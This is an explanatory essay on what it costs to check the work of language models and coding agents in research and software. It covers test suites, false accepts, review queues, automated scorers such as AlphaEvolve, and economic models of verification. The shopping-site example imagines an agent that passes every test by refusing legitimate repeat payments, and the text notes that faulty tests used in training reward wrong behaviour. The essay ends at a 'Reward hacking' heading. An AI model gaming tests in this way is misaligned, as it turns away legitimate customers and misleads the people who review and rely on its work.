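# Language models in scientific research and software development, and the cost of checking their work

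## Why research and software suit language models, and why the results are hard to judge

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its makers first train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Computer code, mathematical proofs, hypotheses and scientific papers are all text, so the same program can attempt any of them, and software developers and scientists now use these models to write all four. The models produce this material faster than people can confirm that it is correct, so its usefulness depends heavily on how hard it is to check.

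An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. A surrounding program carries out the command and returns the result to the model as text, which the model uses to write the next command. Earlier coding assistants completed a line or a function as a developer typed. Kumari, in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, describes how newer agents take an instruction, change several files, run tests and submit the code for review with less human intervention. They usually submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base that others review before somebody merges it into the main version.

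### Proposing and checking

Work with a language model follows the same loop in research and software development. Someone states what they want, the model proposes an output, and a verifier judges it. The user (or the agent itself) then accepts the output, revises it based on what went wrong, or drops it.

Verification, or checking, means establishing that an output is correct and does what its user wanted. The verifier can be a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones; a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language; an experiment; another model; or a person. The verifier checks the output against a specification, which states what the output must do or show. Verification cost is the time, money and expert attention needed to reach a verdict on one output.

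For example, an online shop might sometimes charge a customer twice. A developer gives an agent the specification that a customer who presses the pay button twice in a row pays once. The agent reads the payment code, changes it and runs the shop's test suite. Two tests fail, the model receives the error messages as text, and its next version passes. The developer then reads the change and merges it. Two verifiers checked this fix: the test suite, which took little effort to run and ran after every attempt, and the developer, whose review took more effort and happened once, at the end.

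A false accept occurs when a verifier passes a wrong output. For example, a software fix can pass tests that never imitate a slow connection, then fail on one. A false reject occurs when a verifier fails a correct output, as when a test requires the exact wording of an old message that the fix has harmlessly changed. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of the Qwen language models, calls a set of tests faithful when it makes neither mistake. Developers also use these verdicts to train models, in which case a false accept rewards wrong behaviour and a false reject penalises correct behaviour.

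When a model keeps trying until an answer passes a check, wrongly rejecting a correct answer usually just leads to another attempt. Wrongly accepting an incorrect answer ends the search with that answer, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Suppose a test suite passes one wrong fix in twenty, and an agent that cannot find the right fix submits twenty different wrong ones. If the tests err independently on each fix, the chance that at least one wrong fix passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

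### What makes the two fields promising

A working program or a true result is valuable partly because it is very easy to copy, so once one person has it, everyone can use it. Most of the work of producing one is also digital. Developers, theorists and statisticians work with files and commands, as experimenters do for much of their work, so an agent can take part without handling physical objects.

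There is also more research than anyone can read. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, an economist's model of peer review, reports that in 2025 the publisher Elsevier received more than 4.2 million article submissions, up from 3.5 million the year before, and the preprint server arXiv received 284,486, or about 780 a day. A model can search and summarise far more of this than a person can. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, writes that machine-learning systems can scan large data sets for patterns people might miss, and that language models can help connect those patterns to possible explanations.

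Attempts can also run in parallel. In Kumari's example, one agent fixes a bug while another develops a new feature and a third checks existing code. Some feedback is also automatic. When a developer or an agent sends new code to a shared project, a service commonly builds the program, runs the tests and scans for security holes. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, notes that mathematicians already check model-written proofs with the proof assistant Lean and that programmers check model-written code with unit tests (tests of one small part at a time). He predicts that this practice will spread to other knowledge work.

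Automatic feedback matters as much for training models as for using them. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training a model to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It defines verifiability by five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Its main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses an elaborate form of guess-and-check on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. A program can measure any proposed packing, so the system can discard thousands of bad ones with little computation. The evidence for the "law" is weaker. The essay points out that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify and that models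 have so far solved most of them, but if hard-to-verify benchmarks never become popular, as it also says, then the record contains few cases that could have contradicted the law.

Developers now hand a large volume of work to agents, though the counts differ. GitHub, the biggest host of shared code, says that agents started over 40% of its pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. The Japanese outlet @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* adds, from GitHub's report, that agents started 110 million pull requests that month, and that 90% of these were merged into the main version of their project within two weeks, against about 86% of the rest. A merge shows that a person or an automatic rule accepted the change, not that the change is correct. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open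 source software code* (2026) counted only pull requests with an agent as co-author, in a million critical open-source repositories, and found a rise from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The two shares do not contradict each other, because they cover different months and projects and use different ways of detecting an agent, but the lower one suggests that 40% may be too high for software that much else depends on.

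The share is higher still at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its stock-market filing states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026 and that its engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human edits, and that it draws on internal records no third party has verified. The tasks are getting longer as well as more numerous. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of task models can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

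### Finding and checking

Handing work to an unreliable producer makes sense if checking the work is much easier than doing it, and people have long had the intuition that it usually is. According to Inference's *When existence is inefficient*, a proof, theory or design is often hard to discover, but once somebody has found it, there are good ways to verify that it works. Computer scientists have made this intuition exact for one kind of problem. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution, and P is the class for which an efficient method finds a solution or shows that none exists. Every problem in P is also in NP, and whether NP contains any others is one of the largest open questions in computer science.

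A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. The player must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving a hard one can take an hour of trial and error, but a child can check a filled grid by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes and making sure that the digits printed at the start are unchanged. The rules are complete and the grid contains everything the checker needs, so a grid that passes is certainly correct, however unreliable the solver. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) argues that an unreliable language model is likewise acceptable where a solution is far easier to verify than to generate.

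A large code change has none of these advantages. It has to work correctly on every input it receives, but tests cover only some of them. Even a small function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Reading the code instead may not save time. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* acknowledges that, for some data-processing programs, following someone else's code and verifying that it works takes as long as writing it.

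Checking software also has a theoretical limit. By Rice's theorem, which the Qwen Team cite, no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. This rules out a universal checker for the code that models write. Somebody can still prove a particular program correct, and a programmer can write a program in a way that makes a proof possible.

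How hard a result is to check also depends on how many requirements it is checked against. The same piece of software takes little work to check against a thin specification and a great deal to check against a full one. The verifier's-law essay says that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build and that any layperson can check it quickly. That seems right for what appears on the screen, but a layperson cannot see whether the site stores passwords safely or will hold up under a million visitors at once.

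Empirical claims are hard to check because the evidence lies outside the output. In the essay's example, anyone can propose in a second that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years. Reading the proposal more closely does not help, because it contains no evidence about whether it is true. Cory-Wright points out that fields use different checks (reproducible experiments in physics, laboratory work in biology, clinical trials in medicine) and that none of these can keep up with the rate at which models now propose ideas.

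People can make solutions easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check a solution to a competition problem, and a good set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise. *Rethinking verifiability* argues that without the key, verifying a solution to a competition problem is almost as hard as generating one, because the best way to check it is to work out the answer again. The Qwen Team goes further and claims that for coding agents, verification is now becoming harder than generation.

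### Why the results are hard to judge

Research questions don't yet have known answers to check a model's results against. Much software can be checked with tests, but someone has to write them, and they are only as good as that person's idea of what the program should do.

The Qwen Team observes that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. In the example of the shop's double charge, an agent could meet the specification as written by refusing any second payment from the same customer within an hour. Every test would pass, but the shop would turn away legitimate repeat orders until somebody complained.

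Errors of this sort show up late, and so do errors in research. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that model-written code may run without raising an error while implementing the wrong algorithm. It also cites a finding by Si and colleagues that ideas from AI systems lose more of their apparent quality than human ideas do once someone carries them out. Cory-Wright recalls that scientists have spent years building on claims that at first looked convincing but were later overturned, sometimes because the measurements were flawed or an assumption was false.

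The way a piece of work was written used to give readers some early warning of poor quality. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that the labour of producing a plausible paper served as a rough filter, since few people would go to that trouble for nothing, and that language models have removed much of that labour without making checking comparably easier. A study by Kusumegi and colleagues, cited by Achim, offers some support. More sophisticated writing was associated with less success in later publication among manuscripts whose authors had used a language model, but with more success among human-written ones.

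Ma lists the slow work that remains. A checker has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including those the author left out), see whether the evidence supports the claim, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations. The author puts the argument together only once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to do this checking.

Few people can check any given paper or program, and they are busy. Achim reports industry data showing that reviewers accepted 43% of journals' invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the number of acceptances must have stayed about level or risen a little. The supply of reviewing therefore held steady while submissions grew. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calculates that if one researcher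 can produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewers' capacity stays fixed, each manuscript gets roughly 1/k of the checking it got before. Achim's model suggests the decline could be worse, because its reviewers offer less time as the expected value of what they review falls. This is a theoretical result that nobody has yet observed at scale.

Developers report the same pressure. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, surveyed 28,945 of them, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*. Of these, 58% said they need more time to review what AI produces, and 42% said they need more time to correct or rewrite it. Among those who use AI regularly, 76% said they code faster. These answers are self-reported, so they show that developers find checking a burden, but not whether it takes as much time as they save by coding faster.

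Quality also has several dimensions, and one verifier rarely covers them all. For scientific work, Ma separates novelty, significance and validity (whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims). A reviewer who knows the field can often form a first opinion on novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure, but judging validity requires following the whole chain of reasoning. In software, tests give evidence of whether code is correct but show almost nothing about whether it is useful, whether another developer can understand it, or whether the team can still maintain it next year. A change can be excellent in one of these respects and poor in another.

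### Three separate questions

Whether an output meets its specification, whether the specification is the right one, and whether anyone understands the result are separate questions, and they can have different answers. Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers, and its specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that specification, which should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Once somebody adds that requirement, a model might write a routine that meets it and runs twice as fast as the usual one, but depends on a trick that nobody on the team can explain.

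When building training tasks for coding agents, the Qwen Team checks separately whether the instruction expresses what the task's author intended and whether the tests match the instruction. It found instructions referring to private Slack discussions that an agent could not open, and tests that required a typo in the output. The team then built an automatic judge and scored its verdicts against human annotations using F1, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were right with the share of actual positives it found. Across five set-ups, the judge scored 91 to 95 out of 100 on whether the instruction was clear and 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched. The gap is only rough evidence that tests are harder to judge, since F1 depends on how common each fault is in the sample. But it fits the team's explanation that a judge has to read the source code to work out what the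 tests cover.

Understanding is the hardest of the three to measure, and the easiest to skip when the tests pass. The JetBrains survey offers a related measure, finding that 46% of developers felt less ownership of their code, but a developer can feel this way and still know how the code works. Anthropic's filing treats understanding as a safety issue. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of its most advanced models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

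How much of the checking machines can take over depends on which of these questions is being asked. Martin Monperrus, who writes on software engineering, argues that people should stop checking what AI produces, because a model can draft fifty papers in the few hours a careful reader needs for one, and overloaded reviewers end up approving work they haven't read. He proposes that AI do the reviewing as well. This is at least coherent for checking whether code meets its specification, since more computing power allows more checking. Choosing the specification is harder to hand over, because it depends on what people want, and they may not know that until they see a counterexample. And if models both write and approve a change, possibly no person will read it until someone has to alter it and must work out from scratch what it does.

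## The arithmetic of checking: when a model's output is worth having

Whether a model's output is worth having depends on the time it takes to get, check and correct it, and on the harm done by mistakes the check misses. Suppose a person can do a task alone in H hours. With a model, getting the output takes g hours (mostly writing the request and waiting) and checking it takes c hours. The output is right with probability p. The check has a false-reject rate a, the share of right outputs it rejects, and a false-accept rate b, the share of wrong outputs it accepts. When the check rejects an output, the person does the task by hand. When it accepts a wrong output, the mistake does harm later, and L is the size of that harm, measured in hours of work so that it can be added to the other quantities.

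| Output | Verdict of the check | Probability | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | pass | p(1 − a) | none |
| right | fail | pa | H |
| wrong | fail | (1 − p)(1 − b) | H |
| wrong | pass | (1 − p)b | L |

Multiplying each cost by its probability, and adding g and c, which the person pays every time, gives the expected cost of using the model:

g + c + [(1 − p)(1 − b) + pa]H + (1 − p)bL

The model is worth using when this comes to less than H. With a perfect check, a and b are zero and the expression becomes g + c + (1 − p)H, which is below H only if g + c is below pH, the labour the model saves on average. If a task takes four hours and the model gets it right 70% of the time, getting and checking the output must take less than 2.8 hours. At 20%, the limit is 48 minutes.

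The ratio of checking time to working time therefore matters as much as accuracy. *The Checking Problem* (2026) applies the same criterion to the use of AI in regulated firms. Using a model to pull fields out of documents is worthwhile even when a person reviews every output, because checking a field is much quicker than finding it. It isn't worthwhile for work that consists mostly of judgement, because checking a decision takes nearly as long as making it.

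### A worked example

Suppose that, for the same four-hour task, p = 0.7 and g is close to zero. Checking takes one hour, never rejects a correct output (a = 0), and passes one wrong output in five (b = 0.2). The check then rejects 24% of all outputs, which adds 0.96 hours of rework on average, and passes another 6% that are wrong. If each wrong output that passes wastes 20 hours, these add 1.2 hours on average and the total is 3.16 hours, a saving of about 50 minutes. If each wastes 40 hours, the total is 4.36 hours, longer than doing the task alone. Skipping the check would take even longer on average in both cases.

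| Cost of an accepted mistake (L) | Person alone | Model, no check | Model, one-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4 | 1.5 | 2.26 |
| 20 hours | 4 | 6 | 3.16 |
| 40 hours | 4 | 12 | 4.36 |

With these numbers, accepting the output unchecked takes the least total time if a mistake would take less than about 8 hours to fix. Checking it is best between 8 and 34 hours, and doing the task by hand is best above that. So a developer can sensibly accept a throwaway script without reading it and still refuse to let a model work on the payment system.

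The comparison assumes that a person working alone never makes mistakes, which biases it against using the model. Suppose people get this task wrong 5% of the time, with the same consequences. At L = 40, the expected total for doing the task by hand is then 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 6 hours. The total for using the model is 4.84 hours, including the same 5% risk on any rework, so the model is now the better choice even though neither it nor the check has improved.

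Rework may also take less than H, because a rejected draft can still be useful. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical model of a worker who decides whether to delegate and how hard to check, includes a factor that scales the effort of redoing the task. Setting the factor at 0.8 instead of 1 barely changed the worker's behaviour. The effect is also small in the worked example, where cutting rework by 20% saves about 12 minutes. It would matter much more for a language model whose drafts usually fail but need only small repairs.

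### What review time does to a large speed-up

Published data allow a rough version of this calculation for professional work. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan and colleagues, is a benchmark in which experts compare a model's deliverable with a human professional's. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses GDPval's figures for one set of tasks. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a deliverable, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes and beat the expert's version 39% of the time.

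Counting generation alone, GPT-5 is about 90 times faster than the expert. With the same figures, 39% as p and a perfect check, the formula gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert alone. This estimate is pessimistic, because a draft can lose the comparison and still be usable. At the other extreme, if repairing a failed draft took no time, only generation and review would remain and the work would be 3.56 times faster. Even instant generation would raise that to only about 3.7.

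GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models probably win more often. If a model won 80% of the comparisons, the total would fall to about 194 minutes, making the work 2.1 times faster, but the ceiling would stay at 3.7 until review became faster. That ceiling depends on the 109 minutes graders took to review, and someone who has to sign off the work might take longer or might skim. The calculation in *GDPval* also assumes that review is perfect, as *Counting the Bandages* points out.

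A person can also ask the model to try again instead of redoing the task themselves, and *GDPval* includes a version of this strategy. If the check is perfect and attempts are independent, the model needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected time is (g + c)/p. This is less than H when g + c is less than pH, the same condition as before. With the averages above, it comes to about 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster than the expert. But attempts are rarely independent, since a model that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

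With an imperfect check, retrying also gives wrong outputs more chances to pass. In the four-hour example, 7.9% of tasks end with a wrong output if the model keeps trying until one passes, compared with 6% if the person takes over after the first failure. The total for retrying is 2.89 hours when L is 20, which is less than the total for taking over, but it rises to 4.47 hours when L is 40, which is more.

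The false-accept rate can rise as models improve and errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, cites research showing that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. In the four-hour example, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut accepted mistakes from 6% of outputs to 2% if reviewers still missed 20% of errors. If they miss 60% because errors are rarer, the figure stays at 6%. An increase in volume can also outweigh a lower error rate. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, better screening halves the errors an agency's reviewers make per application, but AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

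### Trusting, checking or ignoring

In the formula, a person can always fall back on doing the work, but someone reading a scientific paper usually cannot repeat the research. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a reader who can trust a paper, verify it or ignore it. A correct paper is worth V to the reader, relying on a wrong one does damage D, and a check costs C and always gives the right verdict. Verifying is better than ignoring if the probability that the paper is correct is above C/V, and better than trusting if that probability is below 1 − C/D.

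If V is 10 hours, D is 40 and the checking time C is 2, the reader should verify any paper whose chance of being right is between 20% and 95%. This range narrows as checking takes longer, and it disappears when C reaches VD/(V + D), which is 8 hours here. At 8 hours or more, the reader never gains by verifying, and should trust papers that are at least 80% likely to be right and ignore the rest. If writing tools then lowered the average chance to 75%, and the reader could not tell correct papers from incorrect ones without checking, the best choice would be to ignore them all.

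### When valid results are rare

In a search for new proofs, drugs or materials, nearly every candidate is wrong, and an expert has to find the few that are right. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates, of which 1% are valid, and an automatic filter correctly classifies 95% of the valid ones and 95% of the invalid ones. On average, the filter passes 9.5 of the 10 valid candidates and 49.5 of the 990 invalid ones. Only about 16% of the 59 that pass are valid, even though the filter is 95% accurate. If an expert spends 8 hours checking each candidate, finding a valid result takes about 50 expert hours, compared with 800 without the filter.

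The expert time needed per valid result depends much more on false accepts than on false rejects. If the filter wrongly passed 1% of invalid candidates instead of 5%, the time would fall from 50 hours to about 16. If it wrongly failed 1% of valid candidates instead of 5%, the time would fall only to 48. Reducing false accepts is therefore the better way to save expert time, unless it is very important not to lose a valid result. Some filters are designed never to discard a valid result, and they pass more invalid ones in exchange. The time also rises when valid candidates are rarer. If only one in a thousand were valid, experts using the original filter would spend about 430 hours per valid result.

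Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study what happens when the results of such a search go back into the model. In their loop, a model generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, the system stores what the verifier accepts, and the model trains on the store before the next round. Let M be the share of candidates that are valid and new, U the share that are invalid, r the chance that a new valid candidate passes, and b the false-accept rate as before. When new valid results are rare, the share of newly accepted candidates that are invalid is roughly

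bU / (rM + bU)

With the filter above, 84% of accepted candidates are invalid. Reducing that share to half would require a false-accept rate of about 1%, and reducing it to a tenth would require about 0.1%. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, M falls, and the tolerable false-accept rate falls in proportion unless the model also produces fewer invalid candidates. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. A false accept is worse here than in a single search, because training on it can make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

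*NOVA* also includes a budget. If generating a candidate costs $1, checking it costs $99 and the system checks every candidate, $10,000 pays for 100 candidates. Free generation would raise that to 101. The paper calls this regime verification-dominated, meaning that the rate of discovery depends almost entirely on how many candidates the system can afford to check. Cheaper generation helps again if a cheap filter can pick out the promising candidates, so that the system doesn't have to check them all. The paper notes that the best split of the budget between generating and checking then depends on how good the filter is.

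*NOVA* suggests a formula in which the cost of a single check grows with the candidate's length raised to a power β of at least 1. With β = 1.5, a proof twice as long costs about 2.8 times as much to check. This is reasonable for a reader who must keep earlier steps in mind while following later ones. The formula fails for a long proof that spells out every step and is easier to follow than a terse one, and it fails badly for short empirical claims such as the one about the bison-and-broccoli diet.

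Avestimehr and colleagues also suppose that the false-accept rate falls steadily as the verifier puts more effort into each candidate. If doubling the effort halves the rate, their formula implies that a tenfold fall in M requires about 3.2 times the effort per candidate. They derive the formula for the case where checking takes little effort compared with generation. Solving the same problem for the verification-dominated regime, where the opposite is true, gives a tenfold increase in effort instead. In both cases the extra effort helps only if it catches new mistakes. A reviewer who misunderstands a definition will not notice the problem by reading the proof twice, and the paper lists correlated errors among the things its model leaves out.

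### Limits on the whole process

Checking, testing and discussion take up much of the time needed to deliver software, and writing code faster doesn't shorten them. If writing code takes 30% of delivery time and becomes ten times faster, the total time is 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original, so delivery is only about 1.37 times faster. Instant writing would make it 1.43 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The calculation assumes that the other work takes the same time as before, but it can take longer. If review took 20% of the original time and now takes 50% longer because the changes are larger or less familiar, the total is 0.83 of the original and delivery is only about 1.2 times faster.

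Waiting adds to the time that checking takes. A reviewer might handle ten items a day on average, with items arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(10 − arrivals per day) days. At 8 arrivals a day, this is half a day. At 9.5, it is two days, although the reviewer has less than a fifth more work. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit.

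*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulated software teams and found the same steep rise in waiting time as reviewers got busier. It compared the simulation with a standard approximation in which waiting time is also proportional to the average of two measures of irregularity, one for arrivals and one for review times. Both measures equal 1 in the simple model. If agents submit work in bursts and the arrival measure rises to 4, the average becomes 2.5. At 8 items a day, the wait before review then rises from 0.4 days to 1 day, although the reviewer has no more work than before.

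*Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can reduce the average human time per task but increase the average wait. This can happen when review times are irregular. Suppose tasks reach one person at random, one every eight hours on average, and each takes exactly four hours. The average wait before the person starts a task is two hours. Now a model drafts every task, and the person spends two hours checking each draft, then another four hours on each of the 45% that fail. Average human time falls to 3.8 hours. But each task now takes either two hours or six, and the six-hour tasks delay those behind them, so the average wait rises to about 2 hours 11 minutes.

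These formulas assume that the reviewer works at a fixed speed and standard. A real reviewer with a long queue may read less carefully, which shortens the queue but raises the false-accept rate, so the harm appears in L instead of in waiting time. The delays companies have measured are therefore better evidence of the size of the problem than these formulas.

### How fixed is the capacity to check?

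Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on the difference between what machines can do and what people can check. Each task has two costs. The cost to automate depends on how complex the task is, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

wage × feedback latency / experience

where feedback latency is the time it takes for the true result to become known, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment in a start-up, and experience is the checker's accumulated practice in the field.

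Catalini and colleagues use these costs to define two shares of tasks. Agent measurability is the share for which the cost to automate is below the human wage. Human measurability is the share for which the cost to verify is below a verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to check the task. The measurability gap is agent measurability minus human measurability. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to verify, and 35 are both, the gap is 10 percentage points. But 25 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from this group, which they call the Runaway Risk Zone. The gap can understate the danger because it also subtracts tasks that people can affordably check but machines cannot do cheaply (15 in the example).

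The theory predicts that agent measurability approaches 100% as computing power grows, while human measurability stays limited by experience. Human measurability may fall, because people gain experience by doing the routine work that agents take over. In the simplified version of the model, if hands-on work and practice both halve, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles at a given wage. The paper calls this the missing junior loop and cites a 16% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That figure does not show that anyone has become worse at checking, and the skills may take years to erode.

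The formula for the cost to verify has no term for the length or difficulty of the work, so its results differ from those of *NOVA* in some cases. A proof assistant can quickly check a 200-page proof written in its language, so the formula gives that proof a low cost to verify. An expert may need months to read the same argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and it is not clear how the formula would count that time, since the truth "becomes known" only when the expert finishes. Latency seems to be the better guide for empirical claims, and length for proofs.

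The core model also takes the wage and the verification budget as given, but the expected-cost formula suggests where the budget comes from. Compared with accepting an output unchecked, a check is worth at most (1 − p)(1 − b)(L − H) − paH. In the four-hour example with L = 20, that is 3.84 hours. Now suppose a mistake causes a total loss of 20 hours, but the company that uses the model bears only 5 of them and its customers bear the rest. The check is then worth about 14 minutes to the company, so it skips a one-hour check that would be worthwhile for the company and its customers combined. Catalini and colleagues describe this problem across the whole economy and argue that strict liability or compulsory insurance would raise the budget. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, quotes Catalini comparing unverified deployment to technical debt, the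 software term for shortcuts that create extra work later.

The most important assumption in Catalini and colleagues' model is that human capacity to check is nearly fixed. In the model, training on simulated cases raises experience, and tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect shorten the latency. But they assume these improvements will be slower than the growth of computing power unless people invest in them deliberately. Part of the scarcity also comes from their definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, like a unit test, they count it as execution, so verification includes only the checks that machines cannot yet do, even though a test suite that replaces an hour of reading still saves someone that hour. They allow for models that check other models, at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but they assume a large penalty for shared mistakes without measuring it.

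People can also move from producing to checking. If a team spends 30% of its time writing code and 20% reviewing it, making writing ten times faster frees 27% of its time. Spending all of that on review would more than double review time, if the people who wrote the code can review it. That is plenty if the team delivers as much as before, but if it produces ten times as many changes, it needs ten times the review.

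When a reviewer is near capacity, small changes in capacity have large effects. For the reviewer who gets 9.5 items a day, a tool that raises capacity from 10 items a day to 12 cuts the average time from two days to less than half a day. If the team responds by submitting 11.5 items a day, the average goes back to two days.

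## Tests and automatic scorers

A test suite for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year might include one test that supplies 2024 and expects "yes", and another that supplies 2023 and expects "no". A program usually passes a suite only if it passes every test.

Judging a change to an existing program requires testing both that it fixes the problem and that it doesn't break what already worked. Suppose a leap-year function wrongly answers "yes" for 1900 because its author forgot that a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A test for 1900 fails before the repair and must pass after it, while the tests for 2024 and 2023 must pass both times. Without the 1900 test, a change that does nothing would pass, and without the 2024 test, so would a function that always answers "no".

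Companies now build such test suites in bulk to train models. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a pipeline that starts from pull requests that fixed a reported problem. For each one, it separates the fix from its tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and adds the tests. The suite must fail on the old code and pass once the pipeline adds the fix. This shows that the tests can tell the old code from one correct repair, but they may still reject a different correct repair or accept a wrong one.

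A developer can use test results to decide whether to merge a change, and an agent can read the failures and try again. A company can also use the results to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program rewards the attempts that pass, and training makes similar attempts more likely. A faulty test does more damage in training than in a single merge, because the model can learn a bad habit and repeat it in every project it works on afterwards.

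### Searching for programs with a scorer

A scorer returns a number instead of a pass or fail, so it can tell a slightly better program from a slightly worse one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses such numbers to search for new programs. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scorer. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

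1. The system draws earlier programs from its store and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The system compiles the new program, runs it and scores it.
4. The best of the correct programs go into the store, and the next round draws on them.

The store also keeps programs that differ in length or complexity, so that the search doesn't settle too early on variations of one idea. The language model does not change. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that all the progress happens while the system runs, with no training on the problem.

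The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a procedure that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The system found this procedure by improving a program that searches for them, and Google DeepMind (2025) counts 15 successive changes to that program. Checking the result is easy by comparison, because anyone can expand the 48 products algebraically and compare 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones.

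*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly uses this indirect method, in which a language model writes search programs. The scorer gives each program a fixed amount of computing time and scores it by the best object it finds. A call to the language model takes a lot of computation, but the resulting program can examine a great many candidates with little.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a summary of the system's first year, lists practical results:

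- It cut the errors that a DNA-sequencing tool makes in detecting genetic variants by 30%.
- On a power-grid planning problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.
- It found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, where people had previously needed months.
- FM Logistic, a transport company, improved its routes by 10.4% and saves over 15,000 kilometres a year.

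These figures come from the developer and its customers. The list includes only successes, so readers can't tell from it how often a search finds nothing useful.

Other groups have since built open-source versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025). The Zarankiewicz work used OpenEvolve to search for grids of zeros and ones that hold as many ones as possible without containing a forbidden pattern. The problem suits the method well because a program can check exactly whether a grid contains the pattern.

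The scorer has to be fast because it runs on every candidate. If it takes 10 seconds, 10,000 candidates need about 28 hours on one processor. If each score required a week-long laboratory experiment, the same search would take about 190 years, with one experiment at a time. The scorer also has to be accurate, because the search keeps the highest scores and therefore favours whatever the scorer overrates. If 10,000 candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be almost four points too high on average. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) accordingly limits the method to fields that have an evaluator, such as algorithms, proofs and code.

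### What tests miss

A function that returns "no" for every year ending in 00 passes the three leap-year tests, although it is wrong for 2000. Adding a test for 2000 would catch that error. But nobody has specified what the function should return for 1500, which predates the modern calendar, and the right answer may be different for a historian than for a billing system. The tests can't check this case until somebody notices that it needs a decision.

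Security is harder to test than ordinary behaviour. A test can confirm that a customer who asks for an invoice receives it, but that test will still pass if the customer can see someone else's invoice by changing one digit in the web address. A developer who thinks of this flaw can write a test for it, but an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody thought of.

Tests also check only behaviour. A function that lists every leap year from 1600 to 2400 passes the same tests as a one-line rule, though the next person to read the code will much prefer the rule. Even a machine-checked proof, which can cover every input, shows only that the program meets its specification.

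### Reward hacking

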